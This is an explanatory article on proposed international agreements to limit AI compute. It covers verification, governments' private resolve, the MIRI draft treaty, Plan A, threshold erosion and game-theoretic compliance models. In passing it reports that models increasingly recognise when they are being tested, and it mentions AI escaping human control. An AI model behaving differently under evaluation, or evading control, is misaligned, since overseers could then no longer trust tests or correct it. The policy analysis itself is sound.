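# Verifiable agreements to limit AI compute, and how governments' private resolve affects whether they comply or cheat

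## What is a compute-control agreement, and what does it mean for resolve to be private?

A compute-control agreement is an international agreement that limits the amount or use of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), or requires governments to disclose it. Supporters want to slow or steer the most powerful AI systems, which they fear could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. A government that signs such an agreement can check some of what the other side does, but it cannot see how badly the other side wants to win or how much it would endure to do so. Political scientists call this resolve, and it is private when only the government that has it knows how strong it is.

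As of December 2026, no international agreement limiting compute is in force. Research on how one would work consists of proposals, models and comparisons with other treaties.

### Compute and why governments could control it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. Most of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI work. Engineers measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, imply that Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second at its theoretical peak. At that speed, ten thousand H100s would take just under six days to perform 10²⁵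 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, is the most compute-intensive part of building the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, stresses that serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all use the same chips. This matters to inspectors because a chip that serves customers one day can be used in a forbidden training run the next.

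Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for controlling compute rather than the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to sell them and an inspector can count them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm and send it abroad in minutes. Electricity is physical too, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer to account for chips because electricity has many other uses.

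Very few firms can make these chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. The main exception is China's own industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output measured by computing power. Inspectors who watched only TSMC would miss the chips that Huawei gets from Chinese factories.

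Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them with satellite images and building permits. The 96 sites in its database have a combined power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest by compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Smaller clusters are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a shipping container.

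Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The cap would have to fall over time to keep covering the same abilities, and smaller clusters would then be able to exceed it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a determined state could spread one training run across many modest data centres. Some specialised models may also be dangerous with very little compute, which Sastry and colleagues accept as a limit of the whole approach.

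### The four parts of an agreement

Suppose that two states, A and B, agree on one rule: neither will allow a training run larger than 10²⁵ FLOP. A figure like this is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which an agreement bans an activity or requires governments to monitor or declare it. (Published drafts put the ban anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.)

Monitoring means collecting evidence. For example, B declares that it owns 10,000 H100s. A's inspectors count them, read the power meters and search satellite images for data centres that B did not declare.

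Verification is the judgement that A reaches from this evidence. In a 30-day month, B's chips could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is five times the threshold. If A is satisfied that 90% of that capacity was used to serve customers, the remaining 5 × 10²⁴ is too little for a forbidden run. Two such months would leave just enough for one, so A has to add up the unexplained compute from month to month. The calculation covers only declared compute, meaning the chips that B has reported. If B keeps another 10,000 in a disused factory, A could reach the wrong conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct. A will never be entirely certain, and Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept.

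The response to violations is what A does once it concludes that B has cheated. A might impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or resume its own development. Different bodies can handle verification and response. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, inspects nuclear sites and mostly leaves governments to act on what it finds. The distinction matters because even excellent inspections will not deter B if B expects A to do nothing with the results.

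### Three kinds of resolve

Resolve is how much a government would bear or give up to get its way. In a compute-control agreement, resolve takes three forms, and a government can be strong in one but weak in another.

A breakout is a violation meant to win a decisive lead before the other party can respond. Resolve to break out is a government's willingness to accept losses and risks for such a lead. A government can be tempted to break out even when the agreement benefits both sides. In Gan's model, two countries each do better under a joint pause than in a race, but each could still gain by secretly advancing while the other pauses. The strength of a real government's temptation depends on how much it values a lead and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If government A underestimates government B's resolve to break out, it will inspect too lightly and detect a breakout too late. If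 A overestimates B's resolve, it may reject an agreement that B would have kept, or break out first because it fears B will.

Resolve to keep the limits is a government's willingness to stay inside them when doing so becomes unattractive. Finke describes two ways this can happen. A government may change its mind about the risks and benefits of AI, or a country outside the agreement may start to catch up. An outside country could start catching up quickly, since the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, and concludes that governments would then comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. Governments differ in how much they value their reputations, and outsiders can only guess how much a given government does. If government B is sincere when it signs, government A may wrongly assume that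 B will keep complying under pressure. A may also make the opposite mistake, and stockpile chips because it hears loud opposition inside B, even though B's leaders never seriously considered leaving. B's leaders can themselves misjudge their resolve to keep the limits, since they have not yet felt the pressure and their successors may be the ones who do.

A government's resolve to answer cheating is its willingness to respond despite the cost and risk. In Gan's model, a government that catches the other cheating in time restarts its own AI development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. If B believes that A would not restart, B has a reason to cheat. If B overestimates A's resolve, B complies, and the mistake protects the agreement as long as B does not test that resolve.

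One of these does not imply another. For example, a government that is truly frightened of advanced AI has little desire for a breakout, which makes it a trustworthy partner. But the same fear makes it reluctant to restart a dangerous race, so its threat to respond to cheating that way is weak. Its partner might recognize the fear and conclude that cheating is safe.

### Why governments cannot simply tell each other

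A cannot learn B's resolve just by asking. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why two rational states would fight, since war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer.

One of his answers starts from private information, which is what a government knows about its own capabilities or resolve that others cannot observe. For example, two states might be dividing $100, where a war would cost each $20 and the winner would take everything. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less in a deal, but no split gives both that much. At least one state must be wrong about its chances, and the two could discover this by comparing what they know.

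Both states would gain from clearing up their ignorance, so ignorance alone does not explain the failure. Fearon adds that they have reasons to misrepresent what they know. A state may exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may hide its strength so that the opponent cannot prepare for it, or hide its willingness to fight so that it does not look like the aggressor.

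Fearon uses a small model to show why plain statements can fail to reveal a government's resolve. One state decides how much of a disputed good to seize, and the other can first announce what it would fight for. The second state does best to make whichever announcement leads to the smallest seizure, whatever its true resolve. Resolute and irresolute governments would therefore say the same thing, so the first state learns nothing and the risk of war is the same as if the second state had stayed silent. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914, when Russian warnings over Serbia had little effect on German leaders. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

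Fearon's reasoning about war also applies, with little change, to compliance with an agreement. A government that plans a breakout will promise restraint in the same words as an honest one. A government that would let cheating pass has a strong incentive to threaten a severe response, and one that expects to leave the agreement early will claim to be committed so that the other side holds back in the meantime. A government may also misstate its capabilities, such as the number of its chips or the quality of its algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, but other governments can only infer resolve from behaviour. Acts that an insincere government would be unwilling to take can reveal more than words do, although Fearon warns that even these do not remove all risk of miscalculation.

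### When intentions are known and trust still fails

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, which does not depend on secrets. Each side understands the other's motives perfectly, but an agreement still fails because at least one side would gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and cannot retaliate.

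Fearon also states the condition under which peace becomes impossible to sustain. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, and p₂ its chance if B attacks first. Let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side, as shares of what is at stake. A will keep the peace only if it receives at least p₁ − c_A, and B will keep it only if A receives no more than p₂ + c_B. No division satisfies both when

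p₁ − p₂ > c_A + c_B,

that is, when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of war. Suppose A wins 80% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if it is attacked, and war costs each side 20% of the stakes. A then insists on 60% of the stakes, and B will concede at most 50%.

A breakout resembles a first strike if it wins a lead that the other side cannot reverse. In that case, two governments might be unable to rely on the agreement even if each knew exactly what the other was thinking. A government can also sincerely make a promise that will foreseeably not be worth keeping later. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause in development, so a secret advance takes less and less time, and both governments can foresee this when they sign.

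Private information and commitment problems call for different remedies. If A is unsure of B's intentions, good evidence about them would remove the uncertainty. In a commitment problem, A already knows what B wants, so such evidence doesn't help. The remedy is to make cheating less rewarding for B, through earlier detection, a faster response or a higher penalty.

In practice the two are likely to occur together. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every peaceful settlement. He thinks it more plausible that this advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would keep, and that private information may do more harm when the range is narrow. In a compute agreement, the damage from misjudging resolve would therefore depend on how much a government could gain from a breakout. If it could gain little, the agreement may well survive even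 when A is badly wrong about B's resolve, but if it could gain almost everything, a small error could end the agreement.

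## What limits have been proposed, and what would inspectors need to see?

How much a government could gain by cheating depends partly on what the agreement forbids. A secret training run could put it well ahead if all large runs are banned, but would gain it less if governments only have to announce such runs, because it could do most of the same work openly. Depending on the limit, inspectors may need to check chips, the work those chips do, the abilities of finished models or the activities of researchers.

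### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has published a full draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone can develop it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to control such a system. They think the halt could last decades.

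The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require prior approval and monitoring, and smaller runs require neither. The ban would have covered models that companies were already building in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they expect better algorithms to yield more capable models from the same amount of compute.

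Before starting a training run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show inspectors the training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the data centre, would each have to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list and then approve the run in writing. During training, the coalition's technical body could request copies of the model or order a pause.

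The draft would also concentrate chips in places that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days, governments must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, and they must keep a register of these clusters, updated every 90 days. The number 16 follows from the draft's FLOP thresholds. Running at half their peak speed, 16 hidden H100s would reach the threshold for monitoring (10²² FLOP) in 7.3 days and the threshold for the ban (10²⁴ FLOP) in two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters this small may be hard to find.

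Inspectors need to know what the chips in the declared facilities are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's earlier report suggests keeping logs of chip activity, re-running a sample of the work on trusted hardware, or inferring the type of work from power use and network traffic. The treaty's governing council may also cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile them, withdraw from the treaty and race ahead.

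That council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries that joined would accept the same limits, while those that stayed out would have great difficulty buying AI chips. The two members must also agree before inspectors can make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so either could block one on its own territory. These are also the two governments best placed to attempt a breakout. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that it gives members a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, although no member has ever used it. Under the MIRI draft, a refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence.

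The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and the world has strong controls against misuse.

### A ceiling that rises, then a pause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

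Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a shared ceiling on what AI systems can do in the period before the pause. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and existing companies continue to train and sell models below it. Other countries later accept the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits, but they have little say in what the rules are.

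Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and find existing ones through power use and sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could check what the chips were being used for. The monitoring technology for these checks still needs one to two years of development. Developers would also have to make their research public.

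A limit on capability requires one more kind of evidence, because inspectors cannot tell from a chip count how capable a model is. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose a limit on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Testing a model after training does not fully solve this problem. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that testers cannot yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. The two countries might therefore agree on how many chips each has but disagree about whether a model exceeds the capability limit.

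Plan A settles such disputes by bargaining. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China accepts a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that treaties normally include a procedure for settling disputes, and that governments would hesitate to sign without one, especially since the plan's last resort is for each side to destroy the other's chips. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that case-by-case bargaining with full transparency would still be better than the present situation.

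The critique identifies a real problem when governments' resolve is private. In every dispute over the rules, governments would have the incentive to misrepresent their resolve that Fearon describes, because a government that could accept a ban gains by pretending it can't. A written procedure would leave fewer questions to dispute, but it would not remove this incentive.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that data centres built to be easy to destroy may tempt a government to strike first or during a false alarm. Friedman does not rule out cooperation with China, and mentions more modest forms, such as notifying each other and giving managed access to declared civilian clusters.

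### Announcing large runs without capping them

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement of this more modest kind. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Runs could be any size, but hiding one above the threshold would violate the agreement. The purpose is to give each country warning of what the other is about to build.

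Each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if they did not match. To judge whether a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might also need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. They would need this evidence during training, because it would be too late if they discovered an undeclared run only after the developer had finished and copied the model.

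Daley thinks governments would want this bargain only if both expect AI development to continue and neither believes that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. If a lead could become permanent, the leading country would lose by giving warning and would have no reason to join. A declaration-only agreement is therefore most realistic when the temptation to break out is already modest. It offers little in the situation that most worries Scher and colleagues, in which the first country to build superintelligence endangers everyone, whether or not it announced the training run.

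### Limits on how AI is used

The MIRI draft, Plan A and Daley's proposal mainly address the development of new models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses a wider set of possible agreements, including rules on how AI is deployed in data centres and on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

They expect governments making a serious effort could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years. If a treaty allowed companies to run existing models but not to use them to design new weapons, inspectors would need to know which models were running and at least something about the tasks users gave them. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than confirming that nobody is training a new model.

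Harack and colleagues say detailed rules on mobile devices face severe political obstacles. A drone, for instance, carries its own chip, so watching data centres would reveal little about how it selects targets. Inspectors would have to examine the software inside the weapon, and few armed forces would let a rival do that. Harack and colleagues think research and policy changes made now could reduce the costs and security worries of later agreements.

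### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms erode a fixed threshold, as Finke warned, and Scher and colleagues put a number on the erosion. They use an estimate from 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If this continued after an agreement took effect, a developer could match the results of a 10²⁴ FLOP run t years later with only

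C(t) = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ FLOP.

The compute needed to train a model as capable as those the agreement originally banned falls to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two, and 10²² after about 4.2. The MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could then build such a model without telling anyone.

The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. At the start, 16 H100s would need two years to train a model at the banned level. After two years they would need 81 days, and after 4.2 years about a week. To keep the original protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train such a model, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

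The rate may be different today. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the gap between the two lines would close in two years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments can prepare for a steady decline, but they might get little warning of another jump like that.

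Compute used after pre-training, the long first phase of training, is another problem for limits. Developers can improve the model with more training, called post-training, and they can let the finished model use more compute on each question, as reasoning models do.

The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Inspectors cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can look for large training runs that modify them. The limits do not cover the extra compute a reasoning model uses to answer a question, because the draft counts only computations that change a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Daley concludes from reasoning models that training compute can serve as a warning sign for now,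 but not permanently.

The growing importance of inference also makes a shortcut in the MIRI draft less safe. Inspectors would begin by telling training apart from inference, and would let companies keep running existing models. This works as long as those models cannot do dangerous work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously contribute much to creating superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A data centre running only permitted models could then help its owner prepare a breakout.

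Someone therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A government that had lost its resolve to keep the limits could block the next reduction and let better algorithms weaken them, without cheating. The other government would struggle to tell this apart from an honest technical disagreement.

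Technical evidence alone would not settle such a dispute. Daley recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than findings from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

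### Restricting AI research

The threshold has to keep falling as long as algorithms improve, so the MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as this work did not advance general abilities.

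Much of this research would be hard for inspectors to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to learn whether an idea is worth using, and bigger clusters are easier to detect.

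Scher lists 28 methods that could help verify a ban on research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to watch a meaningful share of them. Governments could also pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

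Scher favours automated checks for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see the rest. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had manipulated it to miss violations.

Inspectors could also catch forbidden research when someone tries to use the results. Suppose a government discovers a better training method on eight hidden chips. It needs far more compute to build a powerful model with that method, and inspectors monitor most large clusters. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors would compare its training code with the list of approved techniques and notice the unfamiliar method. The check fails if the government also has a secret data centre large enough for the final run.

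Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automating research would make them harder to detect. A hidden project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems could do the research by themselves, the project would need little besides chips, and far fewer people would be available for inspectors to interview or might come forward for a whistleblower reward.

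Even so, a ban that inspectors could verify only in part might slow progress considerably. Scher guesses informally that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If algorithms improved at a tenth of their former pace, closing the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP would take about 42 years instead of 4.2. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress may not slow in proportion to effort. Criminal penalties also do less to restrain a government that runs the forbidden project itself, since it controls the police and courts. The same monitoring could be used against political opponents or legitimate scientists, which Scher considers one of the main risks of these methods.

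The table compares the designs. Harack and colleagues' two examples are types of rule, so the particular treaty would determine who could change or end them.

| Design | What it limits | Whom it binds | What inspectors need to see | How it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, and some AI research | All member states; outsiders face a near-ban on buying AI chips | Clusters larger than 16 H100s, code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP, and the work of AI researchers | The United States and China can each veto changes; no end date |
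| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Capability, under a rising ceiling and then a pause | The United States and China, later other countries | Chip production, chip locations, work in audited data centres, and model abilities | Leaders bargain over the rules; the pause runs from 2035 to 2040 |
| Declaration only (Daley) | Undeclared training runs above a chosen size | The United States and China, and through national law their laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators | Chip inventories and records of chip use, during training | What monitors look at changes with the technology |
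| Deployment rules (Harack and colleagues) | Uses of AI in data centres | Member states and their data-centre operators | Which models are running and what they are doing | Depends on the treaty |
| Mobile-device rules (Harack and colleagues) | AI in devices such as weapons | Member states, including their armed forces | Software and chips inside the devices | Depends on the treaty |

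## When does a government with hidden intentions comply?

A government keeps an agreement if it expects to do better by complying than by cheating or leaving. Inspections can make complying the better choice, but how strong they need to be depends on the government's private resolve to break out. Game theorists have worked out what inspections must achieve when both sides know each other's motives. Their results are a starting point for the harder case, in which one side hides its motives.

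### Two versions of the game

Suppose governments A and B each choose between holding back and secretly advancing their AI. Each of the four possible outcomes has a letter that stands for how much A values it.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | C: both comply | S: A waits while B pulls ahead |
| **A advances** | T: A breaks out and B does not answer | R: both race |

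B has four values of its own. In most models of AI competition, A prefers joint restraint to a race (C > R) and would rather race than wait while B pulls ahead (R > S). The models differ mainly on whether A would cheat a partner it knew was complying.

If T > C, a government would advance even if the other complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent. Without inspections, both governments advance and get R, which each likes less than C.

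If C > T, A prefers a joint pause even to a successful breakout, and advances only if it fears that B will. In this trust dilemma, joint restraint is stable because neither government gains by cheating alone, but racing is also stable because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

Inspectors have an easier job in a trust dilemma, where they only need to reassure each side that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone makes matters worse, because a government that is sure its partner will comply knows that a breakout would go unanswered. Inspectors therefore have to make cheating unprofitable.

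In a trust dilemma, fear that the other state will advance can still end an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates the game with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts its description.) If state A thinks state B will advance with probability q, A expects 10(1 − q) from holding back and 2(1 − q) + q from advancing, so it holds back as long as q is below 8/9, or about 89%.

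In this game, A complies even when q is high, in large part because its payoff for being at its adversary's mercy is set at 0. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard that outcome as a worst case. If A valued it at −30 instead, it would advance once q passed 21%. A government that did not want a breakout might then abandon the agreement over a one-in-four chance that its partner wanted one.

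### Which game are governments playing?

Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma, starting from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their own survival. But if the technology is that powerful, a rival might attack data centres to stop a project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that recognised these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

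The argument holds only if governments are well informed and weigh the dangers in this way. Even then, they may race if they distrust each other. In an example from the same paper, the US government thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It builds one anyway because it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one otherwise, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control.

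In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, work out when each game applies. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, the resulting danger harms both countries by an amount c.

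Let D be the extra value of arriving first rather than second. By accelerating against a cautious rival, a country raises its chance of arriving first from ½ to 1 − x. This is worth (½ − x)D, and it costs c. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when

(½ − x)D > c,

and otherwise in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. If x = 0.2 and D = 10, for example, accelerating gains a country 3. It accelerates against a cautious rival if the danger costs 2, but not if it costs 4. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists either way, so the country accelerates too.

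In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also make the answer depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing to maximise safety carries none. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

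In the model, a state that is well ahead may also pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader would then be badly wrong to assume that its rival is as cautious as it is.

Roussel and colleagues believe that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly see the danger. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. These show that concern has spread among experts and the public, but they reveal less about how leaders would privately weigh a catastrophe against a decisive lead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a less hopeful model, a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that as risks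 such as misuse and loss of control build up, they could still create conditions for cooperation.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when an existing agreement would be stable. They have in mind tamper-resistant processors, built into AI chips, that could prove or restrict what the chips do. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and compare it with the value of winning a race, V. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and h is the chance that the first government to cheat goes on to win, cheating does not pay as long as

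V(1 − d)h < 1.

They consider V = 1.5 and d = 0.1 reasonable. With these values, the agreement is stable if h is below 74%, so inspectors have to catch a cheater before its chance of winning reaches about three in four.

Aarne and Petrie point out that the result is sensitive to V. If a government values winning at 2, the limit on h falls to 56%. At 3 it falls to 37%, which is lower than the roughly even chance that Aarne and Petrie expect a cheater to have if it is caught very quickly. That government would rather race than keep the agreement, however good the inspections are. The formula also assumes that losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, which would make cheating somewhat more tempting than the formula implies.

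These researchers would all expect a government to cheat a compliant partner if it thought the prize large and the danger small. They disagree more about the size of the prize and the danger than about this reasoning. But their models leave out that each government makes its own estimates of both. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and assess it in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues treat how bad a catastrophe would be as an objective fact. Country A might be in a trust dilemma while country B, which thinks the warnings are exaggerated, is in a prisoner's dilemma. If A cannot tell which dilemma B is in, it is safer for A to plan its inspections for the prisoner's dilemma.

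### How much detection deters a known temptation

Gan makes that assumption and calculates how strong the inspections must be. Each government in the example values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both comply or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody advances, 20% if one government does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

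- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan has no evidence for the values of survival and control, and offers the numbers only as an illustration.

Suppose that A complies and B is considering a breakout. Let p be the chance that A finds out in time to respond. If A does, it resumes its own development and B gets the value of a race, R. If A does not, B gets T. B therefore expects pR + (1 − p)T from cheating, and it complies if

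C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T, or equivalently p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With these payoffs, B complies if the chance of detection, p, is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A chance this low is enough because a successful breakout would leave B only 0.7 better off than complying, while detection would leave it 1.5 worse off.

Inspectors can translate this into a rate of work. If evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in w months is

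p = 1 − e^(−mw).

Here w is the response window, the time in which A can still answer a secret advance before its effect is decisive. With a window of 12 months, A needs m = 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. (In Gan's model the window shrinks during a pause, so the required rate rises.)

These inspections would deter B without physically stopping it. If B cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, A would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. A is relying on B's calculations rather than on its own ability to catch B, so if A has misjudged what B wants, the inspections offer only weak protection.

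Stronger inspections also cost more. In Gan's example, each government pays 27m, which comes to 0.86 at the minimum rate. Neither will pay more than it gains from having an agreement instead of a race, C − R = 1.5, so the rate m can be at most 0.056. With a 12-month window, that maximum rate gives a 49% chance of timely detection. An agreement is possible because the maximum rate both governments will pay for is higher than the minimum needed to deter them. It is not guaranteed, because both still do best by advancing if each expects the other to cheat.

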